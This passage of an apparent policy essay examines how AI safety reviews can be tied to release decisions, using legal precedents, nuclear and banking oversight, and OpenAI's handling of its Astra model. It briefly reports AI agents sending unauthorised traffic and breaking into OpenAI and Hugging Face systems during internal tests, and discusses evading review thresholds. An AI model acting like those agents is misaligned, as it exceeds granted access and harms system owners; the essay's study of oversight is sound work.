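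The European approach is better suited to checking a panel's optimistic forecast about AI, but it would not always favour safety. Tetra Laval used it to defeat the prohibition of a merger, which the Commission then re-examined and cleared in January 2003, subject to conditions (European Commission, 2004). A developer could use it to attack a ban that rested on a plausible but unproven danger. The approach helps the public only if somebody can also use it against an approval.

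### Thresholds in environmental assessment

Environmental law has used thresholds to trigger review for decades. Since 1985 an EU directive has required an environmental assessment before authorities approve projects likely to have significant effects. The authorities must take the assessment into account but may still approve a harmful project. An assessment is compulsory for some large projects. National governments decide which of many other projects need one, and European Union (1997) rules let them do this by examining projects case by case or setting thresholds.

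The Netherlands set its threshold for dykes at a length of five kilometres and a cross-section of 250 square metres. When the town of Sliedrecht planned a smaller dyke reinforcement, no assessment took place. The plan would have cut off Kraaijeveld, a waterway construction firm, from navigable water. The firm went to court, arguing that the threshold was so high that no river dyke project in the country reached it.

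In the CJEU's *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996), the Commission wanted authorities to check every project individually, even below the threshold. The court rejected this because it would make thresholds pointless. But it held that a government exceeds its discretion if it sets a threshold that in practice exempts all dyke projects, unless those projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. A single harmful project below the threshold does not prove the threshold unlawful.

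The CJEU also had to decide what national judges should do when nobody complains about a missing assessment. Kraaijeveld had not originally raised the point, although it had good reason to oppose the plan. The court held that if national law requires or allows judges to raise such points themselves, they must check whether the authorities stayed within their discretion.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a government set its compute threshold at 10^30 FLOP, far above any existing model, it would formally have a review system but never review anything. A court applying the *Kraaijeveld* test would ask whether the models below that threshold, as a whole, were unlikely to be dangerous. In a 1999 case against Ireland, the CJEU added that governments can't set thresholds by size alone and ignore a project's nature and location, and a threshold based only on training compute is similarly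 narrow.

Developers can also divide a project into parts that each fall below the threshold. Glicksman describes how US agencies have done this to avoid environmental studies, and how courts have often rejected it. The problem is common enough in Europe that *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), a collection of EU court rulings, gives it a separate heading. An AI developer could similarly train several specialised models below a compute threshold and combine them afterwards. A good rule would add up the compute of models that the developer intends to use together.

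### Reasons for not starting a review

In England, the authorities first decided that a planned hospital needed no environmental assessment. Christopher Mellor objected, arguing among other things that the project would destroy a bat roost, and the local authority changed its mind. But in 2006 the responsible minister decided that no assessment was necessary. According to the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Mellor v SS CLG*, she wrote little more in her letter than that the project's nature, size and location made significant effects unlikely.

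British rules at the time encouraged this kind of brevity. Estates Gazette's *Duty to give reasons in EIA screening opinions* explains that rules from 1999 required a local authority to give reasons when it demanded an assessment, but not when it decided against one. As a result, residents who wanted an assessment got no explanation when the authority decided not to require it.

The CJEU partly corrected this in *Mellor* (2009). According to InforMEA, an online collection of environmental law, the decision need not contain reasons, but the authority must supply them when an interested person asks. The reasons, together with what that person already knows, must be enough for them to decide whether to appeal. The Irish environmental campaigner Peter Sweetman later quoted the ruling in a letter to the authorities demanding an explanation. Others could do the same only if they knew about the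 decision and their right to ask.

In 2014 the EU removed most of this burden from the public by amending a directive. Authorities must now publish each decision that no assessment is needed and give the main reasons, with reference to a list of criteria. They normally have 90 days to decide. An AI regulator could likewise publish a short notice whenever it decides not to examine a model that came to its attention. Outsiders could then compare the notices to see whether the regulator treats similar models differently.

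### When nobody starts a review

The European rules still assume that an authority has made a decision. Often a project never reaches anyone who could decide to review it, as with the Australian projects that officers rated low at the threshold stage. Outsiders may then have no record to examine. A developer whose model is blocked knows what it has lost and can hire lawyers, but people at risk from an unreviewed model are usually unaware of the risk.

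American law makes an agency's refusal to act hard to challenge even when someone notices it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. It reasoned that agencies have to choose where to spend limited resources and that a refusal does not use the government's power against anyone. When an agency does act, the Court added, judges have something definite to examine.

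Despite the presumption, a court can review a refusal if the statute tells the agency when it must act. The Court contrasted the FDA's powers with a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate complaints about union elections, and sue if he finds probable cause of a violation. It also left open whether judges could review a general policy of inaction so extreme that the agency had in effect abandoned its duties. Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals but defer to an agency's sensible choice of priorities.

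The ruling affects regulators of dangerous technology too. In a case described by the Justice Department, an appeals court relied on it to dismiss a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to take enforcement action. Courts might treat a refusal to review an AI model differently from a refusal to punish a violation. But challengers would have a much better chance under a law providing that a regulator "shall" review every model with certain features than under one providing that it "may" do so.

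Lawmakers can also make it harder for a dangerous model to escape review in the first place:

- **Sampling.** A regulator can examine some randomly chosen cases below the threshold. If 10% of a government's low-rated projects deserve a higher rating, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. Sampling works less well when dangerous cases are rare. In the earlier example of 200 models, one dangerous model was among the 161 that the threshold didn't flag, and a review of 16 randomly chosen ones would have found it only about one time in ten. A regulator with few models to examine should therefore also choose some because they are close to the threshold or unusual.
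- **Outside alerts.** Scientists, users or rival companies can ask for a review, much as the EU's scientific panel can. The regulator should have to answer in writing within a deadline. In *Heckler*, Marshall pointed out that US agencies must generally explain why they deny a written request. An alert can therefore create a record where none would have existed.
- **Staff reports.** Employees can know about a worrying test long before anyone outside the company. They need a confidential way to contact someone who can demand the evidence, along with protection against dismissal. Staff reports are less useful if the employees share their employer's optimism, or if managers keep the relevant results within a small team.

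Each method can produce false alarms. Competitors might use alerts to delay one another, and a regulator that had to investigate every complaint in depth would have little time for the most serious ones. A short first examination, with written reasons if the case goes no further, would limit the delay and the time spent on false alarms.

### Whether outsiders know enough

Experts may object that outsiders can't responsibly second-guess them. A judge who has never tested an AI model may confuse a trivial gap in the evidence with a serious one. Experts also rely on experience that is hard to put into words, so the panel with the best judgement may not write the best explanation. Fear of the courts can make explanations worse if it leads experts to write for lawyers and add hundreds of unnecessary pages.

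The US Supreme Court expressed some of these worries in *Seven County*, where the majority blamed environmental reviews and lawsuits for slowing or blocking many projects. Glicksman replies that the majority offered no empirical support for this and ignored the harms that reviews had prevented. Columbia Law School cites research finding that between 2001 and 2013, opponents sued over only one in 450 decisions made under the environmental law. This is good evidence that lawsuits are rare, but it doesn't measure how much time agencies spend making their studies harder to challenge.

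Checking the reasoning answers much of the objection, because it often takes far less knowledge than making the decision. The European judges could see that the experts lacked knowledge of the relevant fields without understanding electron microscopes themselves. In *State Farm*, the American judges didn't need to work out how many lives airbags would save to see that the agency had never considered requiring them. Sending a decision back also limits the damage if the reviewers are mistaken, since the experts can explain the misunderstanding and reach the same conclusion again.

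But this method finds only faults that appear in the record. Airbags were easy to notice because the agency's own rule mentioned them. If an AI panel overlooked a new way of getting dangerous answers from a model, a judge who had never heard of the technique would not notice the omission. The panel could also reason correctly from the results of a test that an engineer had set up badly. A supervisor who approves an explanation may still be approving a mistake, as with the US probation officers' overrides.

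Judges are a reasonable check on whether a regulator considered the evidence, heard the right people and drew a conclusion that the evidence could support, but a poor one on whether the tests were any good. Checking the tests takes other experts with access to the model and the raw results, who need to repeat only some of the tests themselves. If they choose which ones after the developer has submitted its results, the developer has a reason to run every test carefully.

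## How a review is tied to permission to proceed

A review can be bounded, explained and checked without affecting whether a model is released. Suppose a panel has 30 days and a fixed list of considerations, finds a model's safeguards inadequate, and publishes careful reasons. An outside evaluator repeats the tests and agrees. If the finding is only advice, the company can still release the model the next morning.

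### Four questions about permission

One can find out whether a review can affect anything by asking what the developer may do during the review, who can refuse permission to proceed, what conditions reviewers can attach, and when permission lapses.

The default is what the developer may do during the review, and it also applies if the review ends without a clear answer. Reviews of a new technology often end that way, so the default may determine the outcome more often than the reviewers' judgment does.

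Someone must also be able to refuse permission to proceed and keep their job afterwards. *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes AI ethics officers and governance councils in most companies as advisory. They can flag a problem and recommend a remedy, but generally can't stop a project. This is one practitioner's impression, not a survey, but anyone inside a company can test it there by asking whose signature a release needs.

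Reviewers can approve a release with conditions instead of fully approving or rejecting it. They might limit the release to 500 vetted users, or allow customers to use the model online but forbid the developer to publish its weights. A condition should be specific enough that reviewers can tell if the developer violates it. A promise to "keep improving safeguards" is too vague for this, so reviewers could instead require the developer to withdraw the model if testers defeat the safeguards twice in a month.

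An approval that never expires can remain in force after the evidence for it is out of date. It might instead end after six months, or as soon as the developer gives the model new tools, unless someone renews it.

### Proceed unless stopped, or stop unless cleared

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in 10 days, but the review takes 30, the longest early access that a voluntary US framework gives the government. The outcome depends on the default:

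| Situation | Proceed unless stopped | Stop unless cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | The developer releases the model | The model stays unreleased |
| Reviewers find it safe on day 30 | No delay | The release is 20 days late |
| Reviewers find it dangerous on day 30 | The public has had it for 20 days | The public never gets it |
| Reviewers are still unsure on day 30 | It stays available | It stays unreleased |
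| The developer hands over test results late | The developer gains time on the market | The developer loses time on the market |

Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and reviewers always find out which after a 20-day review. For every 20 models, "proceed unless stopped" makes one dangerous model available for 20 days, while "stop unless cleared" delays 19 safe models by 20 days each. "Stop unless cleared" is better if having the dangerous model available for a day does more than 19 times as much harm as delaying a safe model for a day. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, it would have to do more than 999 times as much harm.

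This calculation assumes that withdrawing a model ends the harm, which it can't do once the developer has published the weights.

Defaults also change how people behave. A developer that can't release without clearance has a reason to start the review 20 days earlier so that nobody has to wait. But reviewers have less reason to hurry when others bear the burden of delay. A deadline can help, but not if missing it counts as approval, because the cases reviewers find hardest would then go ahead unless someone stopped them.

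### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a small but nearly complete rule of this kind in August 2026, while preparing the model Astra for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a model's training or testing if they receive a top-priority alert about it and can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

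An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the review. Whoever wants the activity to continue must then prove their case "conclusively," which is a heavy burden. If they don't do so within 30 minutes, the activity pauses by default.

The rule is weaker on who can refuse permission and what happens after a pause. OpenAI does not name a person who decides when the three teams disagree, or specify what evidence would let the activity resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as something the procedures "call for", but neither account mentions a consequence for a team that lets the activity continue. The rule also covers an easier case than a release, because staff can restart a paused training run the same afternoon and a false alarm therefore causes fairly little disruption.

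### From a finding to a response at US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a much larger system since 2000, the Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors look for faults at operating reactors, and the operators report performance figures every quarter. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual for the process, sorts faults into four colours by their importance for safety. For faults that could contribute to a reactor accident, the NRC has traditionally drawn the lines by how much they add to the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core:

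| Colour | Importance for safety | Added probability of core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | Low | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The result depends on how long a fault lasted. Suppose a broken pump would add 24 in a million to the probability of core damage if it stayed broken for a whole year. If the operator repaired it after six months, the fault would add 12 in a million, which is rated Yellow. After one month, it would add 2 in a million, which is rated White.

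Some faults do not fit such a calculation, for instance because nobody has good data on how often equipment fails in that way. NRC staff assess these under a separate procedure, Appendix M, by weighing qualitative criteria such as how many other layers of protection remained. They still have to choose one of the four colours, so their judgement has the same consequences as a calculated result. AI reviewers will rarely have a trustworthy probability, which makes Appendix M a better model for them than the table of risk limits.

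The colours determine the NRC's response through a table called the Action Matrix. This is a simplified version of the one in force since May 2026:

| Column | What puts a plant there | The NRC's response | May the plant run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White faults that the operator found itself | Routine inspections | Yes |
| 2 | Other White results | An extra inspection of the operator's analysis and repairs | Yes |
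| 3 | One Yellow result | A broader inspection, including how far the problem extends | Yes |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | The most extensive inspection, and a letter recording what the operator has promised to do | Yes, unless the NRC orders otherwise |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance overall | A shutdown order | No |

Experts choose the colour, but they can't then decide that a Yellow fault deserves no response. An operator can't avoid the response by waiting or objecting, either. If a poor performance figure returns to Green before the extra inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute finding in the old colour. If the operator appeals against a colour, the finding counts until the NRC changes it in writing. A plant in Column 4 stays there until it has met the conditions in the letter. Under the manual, those conditions should be as clear and objective as possible.

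The link is much looser at the top of the scale. No colour automatically leads to a shutdown. In Column 4 only the letter is mandatory, though staff must also consider stronger measures such as a shutdown. They order one if they judge that they no longer have reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public. The plant then needs the NRC's permission to restart.

Operators needed a licence before they could run these reactors, so letting them continue during most reviews is less risky than it looks. A developer that wants to release a new AI model has usually passed no comparable test. The Action Matrix is therefore a better example for overseeing models already in use than for deciding whether to release a new one.

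### A finding at Monticello and a departure from the matrix

The Monticello plant in Minnesota entered Column 3 in the second quarter of 2013 because of a Yellow finding about its preparations for an extreme flood. NRC's *ROP Action Matrix Deviations* records that inspectors completed the required extra inspection in December 2014 and closed the finding. The plant received a security finding in the same quarter, and under the criteria of the time the two findings together put it in Column 4.

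The NRC's staff thought this was excessive. The operator had passed the extra inspection and another on how it identified and solved problems, and there was no evidence of wider trouble at the plant. On 27 February 2015 the agency's executive director approved a move to Column 2 instead. Inspectors still had to examine the security finding, and they added an inspection of the plant's safety culture.

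The NRC calls such a departure a deviation. To get one approved, the regional office writes a memorandum setting out the plant's problems, the response the matrix requires, the response the office proposes instead and its reasons. The head of the reactor office must agree, and the executive director must approve. The executive director then informs the agency's commissioners, and the NRC sends the operator the signed memorandum and publishes it. Staff must later work out why the deviation was necessary and whether to change the rules.

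The current manual also advises against changing a plant's column, which the NRC did at Monticello. A deviation should now change only the response, so that the public can still see how serious the findings were. An AI developer could likewise report that a model crossed a threshold even when the developer thinks the usual consequence is unnecessary.

Between 2000 and early 2021, the NRC approved 23 deviations, or about one a year across roughly 100 reactors. Seventeen increased oversight, and six reduced it or postponed an increase. Several of the 17 let staff closely monitor plants that had just recovered from serious problems. The NRC eventually changed the manual to allow this without a deviation.

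The small number of deviations could mean that the matrix usually prescribes a sensible response, or that the paperwork discourages staff from requesting one. The matrix was clearly wrong in 2006 at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. It prescribed the Column 4 response because one performance figure was Red and another was Yellow, but the NRC judged the actual risk to be Green and applied the Column 1 response. If deviations had not been allowed, the NRC would have had to carry out a major inspection unnecessarily.

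### Warnings without consequences at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had enough capital to stay above the thresholds for prompt corrective action, so its supervisors at the US Federal Reserve had to decide for themselves when a warning should lead to stronger action. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unaddressed warnings about its safety and soundness, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

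According to *Key Takeaways*, from the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, examiners noticed weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for this risk. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March, before the supervisors had finalised the lower rating.

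The review calls the supervisors' approach "too deliberative" because they kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus. It also describes how an old rating made a downgrade harder. The bank's assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, but the new supervisory team that took over in 2021 inherited the good rating the bank had received when it was smaller. If that rating had lapsed once the bank doubled in size, the new team would have had to justify a good rating instead of a bad one.

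Similar delays had happened before. According to the Federal Reserve review, the central bank's inspector general examined 35 bank failures from 2009 to 2011 and found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted on them in time.

A deadline might have helped with some of the warnings. Suppose a rule had required any bank with a warning unresolved for 12 months to hold more cash. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, in November 2021 supervisors identified weaknesses in the bank's plan for obtaining emergency funds, which the bank had only partly fixed when it failed. The rule would have required it to hold more cash from November 2022, four months before the run. But the formal finding on interest rates came only in November 2022, so the deadline for that warning would have fallen eight months after the bank collapsed. Experts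 can delay such a deadline by delaying the formal finding that starts it.

People still disagree about why the supervisors were slow. The Federal Reserve's own review partly blames looser rules and a change in policy that raised the burden of proof on supervisors. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues instead that supervisors were assertive enough, but about compliance processes rather than the risks that destroyed the bank. A new external review commissioned by the Federal Reserve blames a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making rather than deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had already raised the concern that this review might serve to shift the blame. The review's preliminary report mainly reassesses three earlier government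 reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it does little to settle the argument.

The explanations call for different remedies. If supervisors were too timid, a rule requiring them to act on warnings would have helped. If they were watching the wrong risks, the same rule would have made the bank fix less important problems faster. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by attaching firm consequences to whichever test is easiest to run.

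### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from banking, aviation and other fields to AI developers. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time to make a difference. It also argues that these people should be held accountable if they fail to do so. By this definition, an evaluator who can only warn or publish has no control.

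They ask developers to state publicly who inside the company can stop a model, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer must include a named decision owner, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. A developer that has never stopped anything should say so.

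For each important decision, the developer would record beforehand who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse it. The timing matters because an objection written down afterwards may never have had a chance to change the outcome. If a manager overrode a warning, the published summary would name the manager but not the person who objected, so that junior staff could object without harming their careers.

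Naming people can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, and they would therefore judge whether a manager disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, not whether the decision turned out well. This is fairer, but it gives managers a reason to produce good records, which don't guarantee a good decision.

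The requirement that a stop be tested comes from cases in which a power existed but was never used. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. But the number of stops is a poor measure of control, because frequent stops may mean either that supervisors are alert or that the work reaching them is bad. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count decisions that changed after someone challenged them.

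OpenAI's 30-minute rule would fail their test. It has a date and a time limit, but OpenAI did not name a decision owner or say how many pauses the rule had caused. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, which is evidence that it can stop training, but not that the 30-minute rule would make it stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish, for each new model, the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release and the time an independent team needs to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days and its only review team needs 120 days for each. After two years, the developer has built eight models and the team has checked six. If the developer keeps building on models that nobody has finished checking, it accumulates what Rosenbacke and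 colleagues call review debt.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison as a warning, because a long review is not dangerous in itself and a short one can be excellent or useless. The decision to proceed would depend on a second rule. The developer would publish this rule in advance, stating what reviewers must finish before the next step. Developers could manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the first clock late, so an outside supervisor would run the clocks once such a supervisor existed.

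A 30-minute limit on responding to an alert is of little use if nobody realises for two months that a response is needed, and delays in checking are already a practical problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) during internal tests. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. By then, the agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

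Rosenbacke and colleagues also apply lapsing permission to agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a written purpose and an expiry date, and would stop on that date unless somebody renewed it. Otherwise an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

### Whether publication is a worthwhile first step

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to begin by publishing this information, which any company could do alone and without slowing down. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop a model would come later, followed by a law.

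Publication alone does not tie a review to permission. A company could truthfully announce that its chief executive decides everything and no outsider can refuse, then carry on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect much of what developers publish to be fluent and impossible to check, and markets to conclude that the problem is under control. Lawmakers might conclude the same and put off legislation. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in demand for it.

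They argue that openness will be profitable because hospitals and banks will prefer to buy from a developer whose decisions they can defend. They offer no data showing that buyers choose AI models this way, though some may. They concede that without such buyers, the first company to publish would bear the cost and gain nothing.

Still, the first step takes little effort, and the NRC's list of deviations shows what it can achieve. Because the NRC publishes each deviation with its reasons, outsiders can count how often it relaxed its response and judge whether the reasons were good. They cannot do this for an AI developer that keeps its exceptions private. But the NRC can also close a plant, so people read its list knowing that the agency could have acted differently.

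Publication is worthwhile if it includes facts a company would rather not disclose, such as warnings its managers overrode and reviews that were unfinished when it released a model. Publishing only names and principles would achieve much less. After a year or two, outsiders could check whether any decision had changed after a challenge and whether anyone outside the company had gained the power to refuse. If neither had happened, the developer would have used publication to avoid the later steps.

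### Whether reviews are too slow for AI

Many developers would object that AI moves too fast for this kind of review. If a company releases a new model every three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of the time between releases. A competitor that skips the review gets its model to customers first, and the public may be no safer. Monticello's Yellow finding took about a year and a half to close, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

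A review can start before the model is finished. Reviewers could spend the first 20 days of a 30-day review examining a late version while training finishes, then use the last 10 to check what had changed. This would reduce the delay from 30 days to 10, but the short final check might miss differences in how the finished model behaves.

Fast-moving dangers are also a reason to settle the default early. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were still completing a downgrade when depositors withdrew $40 billion in a day. Stock exchanges set in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so nobody has to decide in a panic. The 30-minute rule works the same way, since staff who can't understand an alert in time already know what to do.

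OpenAI's conduct is evidence that a leading developer can tolerate delays. Besides the two-week pause, it reported in August that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. It also acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. But OpenAI chose these pauses and could end them at any time, so they don't show that it would accept the same delay if an outsider imposed it.

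The objection is strongest where a stop binds only one company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed up, as some treaties do once enough countries have ratified them. This would protect the first to sign, but it would let a few large developers block the arrangement by staying out. A law could bind them without their consent, but only where the government that passed it has jurisdiction.

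Some changes can't wait a month. If a developer discovers that a released model is leaking users' passwords, delaying the repair would prolong the harm. The rules could let the developer install the repair immediately and have reviewers examine it within a few days, provided it only removes or restricts something the model could do. A repair that also gave the model new abilities would need to go through the ordinary review.

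## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide once a threshold is reached

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the rules for their own models, and their own executives make the final decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first had to apply its rules to a model that might have reached their highest danger level. A few months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in such a case. One of its reasons was that a company is reluctant to admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are burdensome.

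### From a test score to a release at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of ability, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could make known kinds of severe harm much more likely, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

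The decision to release a model goes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can first ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study.
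4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests changes.
6. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

An indicative threshold is only a trigger, because the group bases its finding on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests. The biological results for the model Astra illustrate how much room this leaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports them both with and without counting refusals as correct answers:

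| Test for the High level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed two of the four thresholds on its plain scores and three when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treated Astra as High, although it suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative. It also treated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, although each crossed only two thresholds in the published results. No fixed number of crossings determines whether a model is treated as High. In these cases the discretion made OpenAI more cautious, but the same wording would let the group set aside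 a worrying score because it distrusted the test.

OpenAI had recently retired two of its three tests for the Critical biological level and added three new ones. It said the thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests, coming closest on the one older test, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. That is reasonable for new tests, but it leaves much of the discretion to whoever sets the thresholds.

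### Who can overrule whom

An appendix to the framework sets out who decides:

| Body | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assess the model and make recommendations | Leadership |
| Leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO designates) | Decide on release and accept any remaining risk | The board |
| Board of directors | Reverse a decision or order a different course | Nobody named in the framework |

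Leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time. It also appoints the chair, who makes the final decision if the group needs one. Leadership can also decide without the group. OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster", so a member who thinks a model is too dangerous can object but can't delay the release by refusing to finish the review.

The group also recommends changes to the framework, and leadership again decides. The chief executive can therefore choose the advisers, reject their advice and approve a change to the rule they were applying. That leaves the board as the only internal check with real power. Its Safety and Security Committee can examine decisions and demand information, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve a release beforehand, so a release proceeds unless the board stops it.

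OpenAI's framework has stronger provisions on records than on outside experts. OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning and to publish its reasons for major releases. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. The group "may opt" to consult outside experts, and OpenAI decides whether a model needs independent testing.

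In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, about its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and OpenAI turned to that framework when Astra's test results arrived that August.

### The Astra decision by date

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
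|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. |
| 18 August | OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold. It promised to revise the framework. |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large training run. |
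| 1 September | OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra. |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the worrying results came from the few days before the first announcement, and the company reached its conclusion the night before it published. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

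The finding that Astra was Critical was itself a judgement based on mixed evidence. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests run by OpenAI's own experts, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system. But Irregular, an outside AI security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also suspected that Astra did well on one public benchmark partly because it had seen old vulnerabilities during training.

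To avoid declaring the threshold crossed, OpenAI could have argued that two systems are not "many" or asked Irregular to run more tests. It did neither, which counts in its favour.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule

The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI published the framework in April 2025. The appendix on safeguards gave examples only for High, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

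OpenAI stopped only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 18 August it confirmed that some training and testing of Astra already met the requirements.

It is also unclear whether the halt rule caused the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused after the Hugging Face incident to secure its training systems. According to Fortune, OpenAI had earlier told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, while OpenAI's own post that day said only that it "may" be.

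That difference affects how long the halt rule applied. If the rule applies only after a formal finding, it applied for only two days before the release, and OpenAI already considered the safeguards ready on the first of them. The framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical, so, as at Silicon Valley Bank, the experts could delay the consequence by delaying the finding. However, OpenAI tightened its controls 25 days before the formal finding, as the framework requires when OpenAI expects a model to reach Critical.

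The other uncertainty is what OpenAI had to specify. It announced its requirements in stages:

- **7 August:** isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent.
- **18 August:** stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and continuous security testing. OpenAI had "defined and started implementing" these requirements over the preceding weeks.
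- **1 September:** safeguards against two dangers, namely people misusing the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised.
- **3 September:** a description of Astra's safeguards in the system card, including alignment tests that can block a model from internal use and an initial period of restricted use inside the company.

If "specified" means deciding which safeguards this model needs, OpenAI had done much of that by 18 August, and work that met the requirements could continue. If it means writing a general standard for Critical models, OpenAI appears not to have published one before the release. Such a standard would state how well each safeguard has to work, so that someone could check whether the next model meets it. OpenAI's published material mostly describes what it did for Astra.

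The looser reading is defensible, because a total halt would also have stopped staff from testing the safeguards on the model that needed them. But this reading makes the rule much weaker, because OpenAI could end a halt by writing down whatever protections it already had, and would then judge for itself whether they were enough.

It is only partly clear who made these decisions. For the release, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI announced that it had restarted the large training run, it did not name anyone who had approved the restart. The run was apparently for a future version of Astra, which could be more capable still. OpenAI restarted it four days before declaring the current version Critical.

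### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

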